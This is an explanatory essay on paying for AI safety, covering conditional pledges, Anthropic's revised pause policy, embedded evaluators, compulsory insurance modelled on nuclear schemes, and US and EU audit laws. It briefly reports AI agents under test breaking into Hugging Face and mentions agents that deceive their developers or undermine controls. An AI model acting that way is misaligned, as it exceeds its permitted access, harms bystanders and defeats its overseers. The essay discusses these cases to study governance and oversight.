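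### A pledge that binds only if others sign

Suppose five developers can each pay 4 for a safety measure, such as a set of shared tests, that is worth 1.5 to every developer. A developer that pays alone loses 2.5. If all five pay, each receives 7.5 and nets 3.5. But a developer that lets the other four pay nets 6, so an ordinary promise to pay is likely to fail.

Making a pledge conditional on others signing changes a developer's choice. The table shows what a developer gets, if all signatories keep their word, under a pledge that takes effect only if all five developers sign and under one that needs only four signatures.

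| How many of the others sign | Five needed: sign | Five needed: refuse | Four needed: sign | Four needed: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Two or fewer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When all five developers must sign, one that refuses cancels the project, so it cannot benefit from the others' payments. It also risks nothing by signing, because it pays only if everyone else does. When four signatures are enough, the fifth developer does better by staying out. Each may then wait for the other four to sign, and the pledge may never take effect.

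The stricter rule has a weakness too, since one reluctant developer can block the project. If the measure is worth only 0.5 per payment to one of the five, that developer would lose 1.5 by joining and will refuse. The other four would each gain 3.5 if it joined, so together they could offer it a little over 1.5 to sign. If they can't agree, a threshold of four would let the four go ahead without it and gain 2 each.

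Economists call such an arrangement an assurance contract. Signatories can pay their share to a neutral party, which returns the money if too few others join. This also prevents a signatory from backing out later. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed that an organiser also pay those who signed if the project failed. If the organiser in the example paid each signatory 0.5 after a failure and charged each developer 0.5 after a success, a developer that signed would gain either way.

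A promise to test a model thoroughly is harder to hold in this way than money. A developer could sign, do less than it promised and still benefit from the others' work, so someone has to be able to see what the signatories do. The pledge also has to comply with competition law, which would probably be easier for five companies funding shared tests than for five agreeing to delay their products.

### Anthropic's condition for pausing

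The developers' best-known pledges of 2026 and the August open letter on cyber defence were looser than this. Anthropic had earlier promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a policy that tied pausing to its lead over rivals. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

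This reasonably describes the lone payer who loses 2.5. But Anthropic's condition differs from that of an assurance contract. If Anthropic promised to pause if named competitors also paused, they would have a reason to join, because their decision would affect Anthropic's. A promise to pause only when it has a comfortable lead gives a rival no such reason. It also doesn't apply when companies are nearly level, which is when Askell and colleagues expect the temptation to cut corners to be strongest.

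*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, says Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else has already released one. It asks why other companies should make such commitments if Anthropic can't. The old promise had a similar problem, though, since a company that expects to lose heavily by keeping its word may break it.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models. Publishing these costs much less than a pause, and Anthropic has kept at least part of the promise. By October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had reviewed several of the risk reports.

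### Who paid for the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion caused by another company's test. There seems to be no public estimate of what the intrusion cost Hugging Face, or of how much OpenAI has paid towards that cost.

Outsiders did part of the work of finding out what had happened. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Their published findings can help any developer that runs many agents at once, so the investigation contributed to shared defence.

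OpenAI has also suffered losses, including damage to its reputation. California sued it in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general described the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the state proves these allegations, OpenAI may have to pay for more of the harm, but a penalty paid to the state would not compensate Hugging Face.

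The market incentives Tsoy describes would do little to prevent such a breach, because the company harmed, Hugging Face, was a bystander and not a client negotiating a fee.

### The promise to let evaluators in

In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to do the same. Matching promises can reduce the risk of going first, because a company that reveals its problems looks worse if its rivals keep theirs secret. But neither company made its promise conditional on the other's.

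Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It said it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

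However, these evaluators have much less freedom than employees. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI often approves the members of the team and chooses which of its staff they may speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo Research because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages.

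OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Apollo Research also got the right to explain publicly what limited its work, which should make it harder for OpenAI to present a narrow assessment as a full one.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He thinks it may well satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies promised to work with outside evaluators. His judgement seems fair for what OpenAI had done by the end of November, but the programme could still grow into what Altman promised. Askell and colleagues' advice to increase openness in steps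 would support starting with a pilot.

In December, it was still too early to judge the results. Even if the OpenAI projects began on the day the company announced them, Transluce's six-week project would end in late December and Apollo Research's four-month project in March 2027. Access also doesn't guarantee useful findings, a concern that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised soon after the pledges.

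It is also unclear how much the exchange of pledges achieved. Altman made his after the Hugging Face breach had alarmed the public, and both companies later signed the White House Accord, so OpenAI might have invited evaluators anyway. The pledge did give outsiders a standard for judging the programme, and journalists and researchers noticed within days that the programme fell short. By contrast, outsiders needed years of testing to discover that networks in MANRS were no better than others at filtering forged packets.

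The remaining difficulty is who should pay the evaluators. If one developer pays for better evaluation methods, its competitors can use them too. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic's $1 billion alone would be 80 times the $12.5 million that seven AI and technology companies gave to open-source security in March. One likely reason for the difference is that evaluation helps a developer defend its own reputation, whereas a fix for cURL helps everyone equally.

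The investment is still only expected, and the arrangement creates conflicts of interest. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, but Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has its own reasons to want customers to trust the models. A fund supported by every developer would make evaluators less dependent on any one of them, though each developer would again prefer that the others pay. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for requiring every frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, which would make it harder for Anthropic's competitors to save money by avoiding scrutiny.

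## Compulsory insurance: from nuclear power to frontier AI

An evaluator may hesitate to criticise the AI developer that pays it. An insurer also takes money from the company it assesses, but it loses money if it overlooks a danger. Some legal scholars therefore want the law to require developers to carry insurance, so that someone with money at stake checks their safety work. The closest precedent is the American nuclear industry.

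### How a premium can change what a firm does

A hypothetical company has $100 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $1 billion of harm to strangers. The expected harm is $10 million a year. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $1 million, and the victims bear the other $9 million. A safety measure that cost $3 million a year and halved the risk would prevent $5 million of expected harm but save the company only $500,000, so the company would not pay for it.

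Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Making it liable for the full $1 billion changes nothing, because a court can't collect money that the company doesn't have. The company also won't choose to insure itself fully, because full cover would cost about $10 million a year, most of it to protect strangers from a loss that the company can escape through bankruptcy. But if the law requires full cover, the company has to pay for the whole risk in advance. A premium equal to the expected loss would be $10 million without the safety measure and $5 million with it, so the company would spend $3 million on the measure to save $5 million on insurance.

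This works only if the insurer can see whether the company has taken the measure. If the insurer charges the same premium either way, the company gains nothing from being careful and no longer has to fear losing its $100 million. Economists call the resulting drop in care moral hazard. Compulsory insurance with such a premium would pay the victims but might cause more accidents.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several ways insurers can limit moral hazard: premiums that vary with risk, inspections, conditions of cover, refusal to pay after gross negligence, and deductibles, which make the client bear the first part of any loss. Insurers may also invest in safety themselves. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash, and insurers lobbied to make airbags compulsory. Trout works for a company that sells insurance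 for AI, though he says it did not fund the research.

The evidence he collects is mixed. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. Insurance against large oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm, but insurance against small, frequent pollution had little effect or made things worse. Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Some have coached employers on how to avoid discrimination lawsuits more than on how to treat staff fairly, and some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who kept damaging findings about an attack from coming out.

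### How Price-Anderson divides the cost of an accident

In the early years of nuclear power, private insurers would not cover the plants. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance and, in return, capped their liability to the public. The scheme now has two layers. Operators required to buy the most liability insurance available from private sources must also join a plan that charges them after an accident, according to the statute as reproduced by OpenJurist.

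The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025. Each site carries $500 million of private liability insurance, which costs a site with one reactor about $1.1 million a year on average. The requirement was $450 million until January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. If an accident causes more than $500 million in damage, the operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. If that is not enough, they may have to pay a surcharge of up to 5%. Altogether, the scheme can raise more than $16 billion.

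The table applies these amounts to three hypothetical accidents.

| Harm to the public | Private insurance pays | Charge for each of the 95 reactors | Left for Congress to deal with |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $47 million | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $500 million | $166 million | About $3.7 billion |

Victims of a very large accident might have to wait for their money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), operators need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the full $158 million would take over six years to collect. The law does not specify a source for any money above the limit.

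The second layer makes every operator pay for the others' accidents, but it does little to reward an operator's own care. Because the charge is the same whichever reactor fails, an operator with one reactor would save itself only $1 by reducing the expected damage in this layer by $95. An operator has other reasons to be careful, since an accident could destroy its plant, but the charge alone leaves it in the same position as the ten firms that shared the benefit of one another's security spending.

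The first layer got its main test in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million available and advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. By 2003 they had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The Congressional Research Service notes that no accident since 1957 has exceeded the first layer, so nobody knows how smoothly operators would pay for a disaster at somebody else's plant.

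### The inspectors and the mutual

Three Mile Island harmed the industry far beyond those claims, because it damaged public trust in every operator, including those that had done nothing wrong. Operators concluded that an accident at any one plant could hurt them all, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which grades each plant it inspects. They also set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders.

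NEIL insures the plants, while the private pool American Nuclear Insurers covers harm to the public. After the accident, the federal regulator began requiring insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged plant. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site, and according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only NEIL sells this cover. NEIL requires its policyholders to belong to INPO, as Trout reports, and uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums. An operator that left INPO would therefore lose the insurance it needs to keep running. This unusually strong selective incentive depends on the government's insurance requirement.

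INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but can turn to the regulator if that fails. In one case it passed damning information about a plant's owner to the regulator, and the owner's two top executives lost their jobs. But peer pressure can also suppress information. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the company that had built the reactor, and embarrassing evidence about both began to emerge. Other plant owners then pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly.

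Trout calls the nuclear industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation, drawing on earlier studies of INPO and NEIL. But he acknowledges that American Nuclear Insurers already covered Three Mile Island before the accident. That pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts its premiums to what it finds, so inspection by an insurer does not guarantee that a plant is safe. Trout takes the accident as a sign that mutuals do better than insurers owned by outside investors, but one accident is weak evidence for that.

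The absence of a larger accident since 1979 also doesn't show whether INPO and NEIL made accidents rarer. About 100 reactors running for 45 years amount to 4,500 reactor-years. If accidents big enough to exceed the first layer happened once in 5,000 reactor-years, there would still be a 41% chance of seeing none in that time. If INPO and NEIL had made them ten times rarer, the chance would be 91%, so a clean record is compatible with both rates. Smaller mishaps would be a better measure because they are more common, but federal regulation also tightened after Three Mile Island, so any improvement would have at least two possible causes.

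### What insurers cover for AI

At the start of 2026, AI developers relied mostly on ordinary business insurance. These policies cover professional mistakes, injuries and property damage, or security breaches, and very few mention AI. According to Trout, brokers expected these policies to pay for most of the AI problems seen so far, such as false answers and copyright claims. Insurers call this exposure "silent AI", and some had begun adding exclusions to end it. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, had announced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

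Other insurers offered policies written for AI. They included start-ups such as Armilla, Testudo and Trout's own employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, as well as the established insurers Chubb and Munich Re. These policies covered small and medium-sized losses to customers. An insurer's willingness to cover a product also gives buyers some evidence that the product is reliable, so developers and their customers have reason to pay for such cover voluntarily.

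Existing insurance policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any one claim. Most of the losses from a catastrophe, such as a hijacked AI agent shutting down a power grid, would probably be uninsured.

The table compares prices. The nuclear figure is calculated from the official premium, and the others are Trout's. The last row comes from his conversations with insurers about what they might charge for a policy of up to a few hundred million dollars, so it is not a market price.

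| Type of cover | Yearly premium per $100 million of cover |
|---|---|
| Liability for a site with one reactor | About $220,000 |
| Typical cyber policy | $50,000 to $500,000 |
| Typical policy for technology companies' professional mistakes | $300,000 to $3 million |
| Catastrophic harm from frontier AI | $6 million to $10 million |

Well above $500 million of cover, Trout expects that insurers would not sell at all unless a government intervened.

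### A mutual that developers would have to join

Trout argues that insurance reduces harm when something is making firms less careful than they should be and the insurer is able and willing to correct it. He thinks firms are most likely to take too little care over rare, severe accidents that hurt people who aren't customers, because the market already punishes faults that customers notice.

He gives bankruptcy less weight than he did in earlier work. He assumes that commercial insurers could cover at most $20 billion for one company, an amount Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay themselves. He was less sure that OpenAI and Anthropic could, but both have grown much larger since he collected his figures in 2025. He puts more weight on the race for customers, founders' overconfidence, and safety research and a shared reputation, both of which benefit competitors who contribute nothing.

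Whether an insurer corrects these problems depends on the kind of insurer and the kind of risk. Trout expects the most from a specialist with a few large clients, since it can afford to inspect each one closely. Its policies should be too large for it to wait for claims and adjust its prices afterwards. He also prefers strict liability, because under a negligence rule an insurer can save money by helping clients show that they followed common practice, and a sole insurer might even prefer that industry standards stay low.

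He therefore proposes that only the few developers at the frontier should have to insure, and only against specified catastrophes, with cover of perhaps $2 billion or more. The policy could not exclude infrastructure failure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The insurer would need a high financial strength rating. Developers could not use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a company that insures itself gets no independent check.

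Governments would encourage AI developers to set up a mutual insurer. If the developers refused, regulators could make existing insurers form a joint pool, which would probably charge more than a mutual.

The mutual would also change who pays for safety research. If a method for detecting hijacked agents cost $10 million to develop and reduced each of five developers' expected claims by $4 million, no developer would pay for it alone, and neither would any of five competing insurers with one client each. A mutual that covered all five would save $20 million in claims, so it could fund the method and recover the cost by adding $2 million to each developer's premiums. Because insurance is compulsory, developers couldn't leave to avoid the charge. But the mutual would have little reason to fund speculative research into entirely new kinds of AI, since that would not reduce claims on its members'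 current products.

A mutual might leave every member better off, but developers haven't formed one. Trout thinks this is partly because competitors find it hard to trust one another, disagree about the dangers and have to worry about competition law. Overconfident founders also see little need for insurance against disasters they don't expect. He finds the nuclear precedent discouraging too. Congress made operators share the cost of one another's accidents in 1975, but the operators created INPO and NEIL only after Three Mile Island. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, might grow into something like INPO, but Trout thinks it has a very long way to go.

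### Where the nuclear comparison is weak

Insurance normally relies on many clients, few of whom suffer a loss at the same time. A mutual of five developers would be much smaller than the group of 95 reactors. If each developer had a 2% yearly chance of a $2 billion claim, the expected cost would be $200 million a year, or $40 million per member. The chance of at least one claim within five years would be 40%, and the mutual would have collected at most $1 billion by then, so it would need capital from the start or a right to charge members after an accident. Charging the whole $2 billion afterwards would cost each developer $400 million, which the largest could afford. One advantage of a small membership is that the insurer can inspect every member thoroughly.

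A more serious difficulty is that several developers might claim at once, because one set of poisoned documents or one new form of prompt injection could affect all their models. If all five had a $2 billion claim, the mutual would owe $10 billion and could turn only to the companies that had just suffered the losses, so it would need money from outside the industry. Nuclear insurers get this through reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. American Nuclear Insurers runs a pool that reinsures NEIL's American property risks, and World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear insurers provide 'certainty' to support decarbonisation* reports that more than 300 companies in 31 countries share nuclear risks in this way. NEIL also aims to hold enough money to survive two losses at its full limit, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed*. Reinsurers might be less willing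 to back AI developers if their other clients all used the same models.

Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums. Incidents such as the breach at Hugging Face provide some evidence, but little about much larger accidents. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose objections Trout discusses, doubt that insurers could tell safe developers from dangerous ones, given how badly cyber insurers have distinguished between safer and riskier clients. Trout replies that insurers can still set conditions. Cyber insurers often require two-factor authentication, and AI insurers could require particular defences against prompt injection. They could also charge developers more if their models are more widely used. This would discourage hasty deployment, but it would not reward developers for making the models themselves safer.

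Insurers have priced rare disasters better when they had considered them in advance. Two large cyberattacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims on American cyber policies came to only 32% of premiums that year. Life insurers, who plan for epidemics, coped fairly well with COVID-19. Business-interruption insurers had not planned for long lockdowns and lost heavily, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had also caught other insurers unprepared. Trout therefore proposes that the insurer search systematically for new threats. But the cyber figures offer limited reassurance, because those policies excluded many of the worst cases, which a compulsory AI policy would have to cover.

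Insurers that compete for clients may also relax their conditions. A developer could choose the insurer that asked the fewest questions, and an insurer might accept low premiums to win business and gather data. Trout's design avoids this by producing a single insurer. But the developers would own the mutual and could vote for lenient inspections. They might also make membership difficult for a new competitor, which could not legally operate without it. NEIL's members had less reason to do either, because American power companies in 1979 mostly served separate territories. They could lend one another engineers without losing customers, whereas AI developers guard their methods closely.

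Some of the harm that collective AI security is meant to prevent is poorly suited to insurance. Attackers cannot insure against the consequences of their own attacks, and insurers struggle to predict criminals who change their methods. Cover can even attract attackers, as it may when extortionists know a victim is insured against ransom demands. A policy could still cover a developer's liability for failing to prevent misuse and require reasonable safeguards as a condition.

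The largest harms would exceed any policy's limit. Suppose that two accidents are equally likely, one causing $2 billion of harm and the other $200 billion. If the limit is $2 billion, the insurer loses the same amount in either case, so it has no more reason to prevent the second than the first. Trout replies that the causes overlap, so measures against the smaller disaster should also make the larger one less likely. That is plausible for measures such as tighter control over what agents can do, but less so for a danger that appears only in much more capable models, which an insurer could ignore without losing anything extra.

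A government could charge developers for the risk above the limit, as Trout has suggested elsewhere. He admits that governments have priced such risks badly. The American flood insurance programme has long had financial trouble. The federal backstop for terrorism insurance charges roughly flat rates, and only after an attack. A flat charge would at least make developers contribute in advance to the cost of a disaster, but it would give no developer a reason to be safer than the others.

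## Audits, fines and the limits of national law

A flat charge makes developers pay in advance for a disaster, but it doesn't oblige them to do any safety work. A law could require the same safety work from all of them, which would also stop a careful developer from losing business to its rivals.

Suppose a safety test costs each of two developers 4, and a developer that tests while its rival doesn't loses 10 in sales to the rival because its product comes out later. Testing alone then costs 14. If the law makes both developers test, neither loses sales to the other and each pays only 4. But a developer that secretly skips the test while its rival obeys the law saves 4 and gains 10 in sales, so it gains 14 by cheating, as much as testing alone cost before the law.

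A legal duty works only if somebody can tell whether a developer has fulfilled it and the expected penalty exceeds what the developer saves by cheating. Somebody also has to pay the enforcer, or the second-order free-rider problem returns.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them. If a model poses a "systemic risk", the company must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk when its training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

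The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, have yearly revenue above $500 million. From 2028 each must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that similar laws in California and New York don't require such audits.

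The Illinois auditor can see whatever the audit reasonably requires. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, but it may black out trade secrets and security details, even in the copy it gives to officials who ask for one.

The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets each developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards. If one developer promises two months of testing and another promises two weeks, both can pass the audit. The law removes the disadvantage of paying for audits, but a developer that tests for longer than its rivals can still lose sales. The Act also fines developers that break their own frameworks, so an ambitious promise carries more legal risk than a modest one. The EU's duty to reduce risks depends less on what a developer has promised, but it is less precise and so harder to check.

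New York's original bill also included compulsory audits, but legislators took them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law requires large developers to publish safety information, report incidents and help pay for a new regulatory office. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

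California already required large developers to publish safety frameworks. On 9 September 2026 its governor signed two laws about auditors. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organisations (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Developers do not have to hire these auditors, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary.

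A developer that hires an auditor gets a small legal benefit, because the audit is relevant evidence if somebody later sues over harm from the model. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that under an early version of the bill, courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. That would have been a much stronger selective incentive, but it would have made it harder for victims to win compensation when the certifier had been careless.

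The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state will open a register of AI auditors by 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell audits covered by the law. Other governments are considering similar rules. DLA Piper (2026) mentions a federal proposal to license the auditors that large developers would have to hire, and a Virginia law that requires officials to study the idea.

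The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also provides for outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), calls the accord voluntary.

| Instrument | Who is covered | Who pays for checking | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
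|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers offering models in the EU, with more duties above 10^25 operations | Developers for their own tests, the EU budget for the regulator | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | In force |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Developers, for both auditor and regulator | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Enacted; fees start in 2027, audits in 2028 |
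| New York RAISE Act | Mainly developers above the same thresholds | Developers, for the regulator; no audit required | $1 million, then $3 million | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that seek designation | Developers that choose an audit; no new money for the state agency | Loss of designation | Signed; criteria due by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors | Auditors, through yearly fees | Removal from the register and referral to prosecutors | Signed; register due by 2029 |
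| White House accord | Six signatories | Presumably the signatories | None | Signed, voluntary |

Illinois and New York solve the problem of who pays for enforcement by charging developers fees. In Illinois, each large developer will owe a share of what it costs to administer the Act, and the agency will add any shortfall to later bills. Illinois has about 4% of the American population, so most of the benefit of its audits goes to people elsewhere. The fees make it easier for the state to protect those people, because its taxpayers don't have to fund the work and developers can pass the cost on to customers everywhere.

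### Is the fine larger than the saving?

The expected penalty for a breach is the fine multiplied by the chance that the authorities catch it. Suppose a developer with a yearly revenue of $20 billion can save $4 million by skipping its audit, and can gain $400 million by releasing a model two months early, in breach of its own testing rules. Both amounts are invented for illustration. The table shows how likely detection would have to be to make each breach unprofitable if the authorities always imposed the maximum fine.

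| Maximum fine | Skipping the audit (saves $4 million) | Releasing early (gains $400 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million: Illinois, first violation | Profitable even if caught | Profitable even if caught |
| $3 million: Illinois, later violations | Profitable even if caught | Profitable even if caught |
| $10 million: New York's original fine for a first violation | More than 40% | Profitable even if caught |
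| $600 million: EU, 3% of turnover | More than 0.7% | More than 67% |

A missing audit report would be easy to notice, because developers have to publish it. But a company that is certain to be caught still won't be deterred if the fine is less than it saves by not complying. New York originally set its maximum fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York Law Journal (2025) calls the new stakes "modest" and reports that the governor pushed for lower penalties.

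Fixed fines also matter less as companies grow. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that Illinois audits, but only 0.005% for the developer in the example. The EU's fine rises with turnover, and its €15 million alternative matters only to developers with a turnover below €500 million. American audits and other heavy duties begin at about that revenue.

Most large developers will probably get their audits anyway, because a public lawsuit by a state attorney general would embarrass them and worry their customers. Illinois could also impose several fines at once, since its Act doesn't say how to count violations. A hurried release is harder to deter because the gain may be enormous and the breach may leave no public trace. The EU could deter one in theory, but only if the Commission were likely to discover the breach and impose nearly the maximum fine. It has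 no record yet of doing either with AI models.

Employees may be the best source of information about such breaches. Illinois forbids developers from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers or violations. DLA Piper notes that Illinois took these protections from California's law, and that New York's law has no such protections.

Developers' own reports will probably miss many incidents. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", but most of the definition requires death, injury or the kind of catastrophe that harms more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would probably count only if the agents had deceived their developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Yet other developers could learn from smaller incidents like this before something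 worse happened.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

In Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Act bars either from having a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But an auditor may still be lenient for fear that the developer will replace it the following year.

California's register could counteract this, because an auditor that loses its registration loses all the clients for whom it needs one. If an auditor earns $2 million a year from each of ten clients, overlooking a fault to keep one client protects $2 million a year but puts $20 million at risk. Reporting the fault is then more profitable if the chance of removal from the register exceeds 10%. For an auditor with only two clients, the threshold is 50%. There are so few frontier developers that auditors specialising in them may have closer to two clients than ten.

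The limits on auditors taking jobs with their clients have also become weaker. According to CalMatters, an earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are auditing the company.

A regulator could reduce these conflicts by choosing the auditors itself and charging developers for the audits. Illinois will start charging each large developer a fee in 2027, so it could raise the money that way. It would need staff who could judge auditors' competence, and it would have to persuade developers to open their most sensitive systems to auditors they hadn't chosen.

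### Who falls below the threshold

A company below the threshold can free-ride on the safety work of larger ones, but there is a good case for exempting it. An audit costs much the same whatever a company earns. A $4 million audit would cost a developer at Illinois's threshold 0.8% of its revenue, and a start-up earning $10 million 40%. Applying the rule to everyone could therefore leave the largest companies with fewer competitors.

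The revenue test, however, measures a developer's sales, not how dangerous its models are. A laboratory with billions in investment and few customers could train one of the most powerful models in the world without needing an audit. Illinois would still require the laboratory to publish basic information about any model it released and to report critical incidents.

New York's law doesn't treat a company as a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or builds products on other companies' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This exempts the firms that deploy agents, which are usually in the best position to stop a hijacked agent before it does harm.

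The gaps matter most where security depends on the weakest link. A criminal who wants help finding software flaws can choose whichever capable model has the fewest safeguards, so strict rules for five developers achieve little once a sixth offers a similar model without safeguards. The gaps matter less if the danger is that a developer loses control of its own agents, because each developer that takes precautions removes part of the risk, and a few large companies may account for most of it.

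A threshold based on computing power may also become outdated. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take a tenth of that in a little over three years. A small company could then build it without meeting the definition of a frontier developer. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly includes findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

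If a law instead applied to any model that showed dangerous abilities, somebody would have to test the smaller models to find those abilities, which would bring back the cost that the threshold was meant to avoid. A cheap first test, followed by a full audit only for models that raised concern, might be a reasonable compromise.

### When countries leave safety to others

National governments, like companies, are tempted to let others pay for testing. If one country pays to test a model and publishes a flaw, the developer's customers everywhere benefit from the repair.

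Olson and Richard Zeckhauser applied Olson's argument about large and small members to military alliances in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). They argued that the largest ally pays a disproportionate share because the defence it buys for itself already gives smaller allies most of the protection they would be willing to pay for. In 1964, NATO members with larger economies tended to spend a bigger share of their income on defence, which fitted the prediction.

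The same reasoning applies to safety testing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a large country values one more unit of testing at 100 divided by the amount that already exists, and each of five small countries values it at 20 divided by that amount. A unit costs 1. The large country stops at 100 units, where one more would be worth exactly its cost. By then another unit is worth only 0.2 to each small country, so none of them pays. The large country gets half of the group's benefit and bears the whole cost, yet the group still has only half of the 200 units that would be best for it.

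Free-riding between countries is hard to measure. Ringailė Kuokštytė, writing for Centrum Balticum, describes two definitions that researchers use for NATO. Under one, a country free-rides if it misses an agreed spending target; under the other, if it tends to cut its own spending when its allies, especially the United States, increase theirs. A country could miss the target without responding to its allies' spending. AI safety has no agreed target, so the first definition can't be applied to it.

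NATO's record also suggests that a spending target without a penalty may need a crisis to be effective. By 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an estimated 11 members spent at least 2% of their national income on defence, four more than in 2019. NATO expected all members with armed forces to reach that level in 2025, by which time the United States was also openly questioning whether it would defend allies that paid too little. A planner of AI safety would not want to rely on an invasion or on doubts about an ally's support to raise spending.

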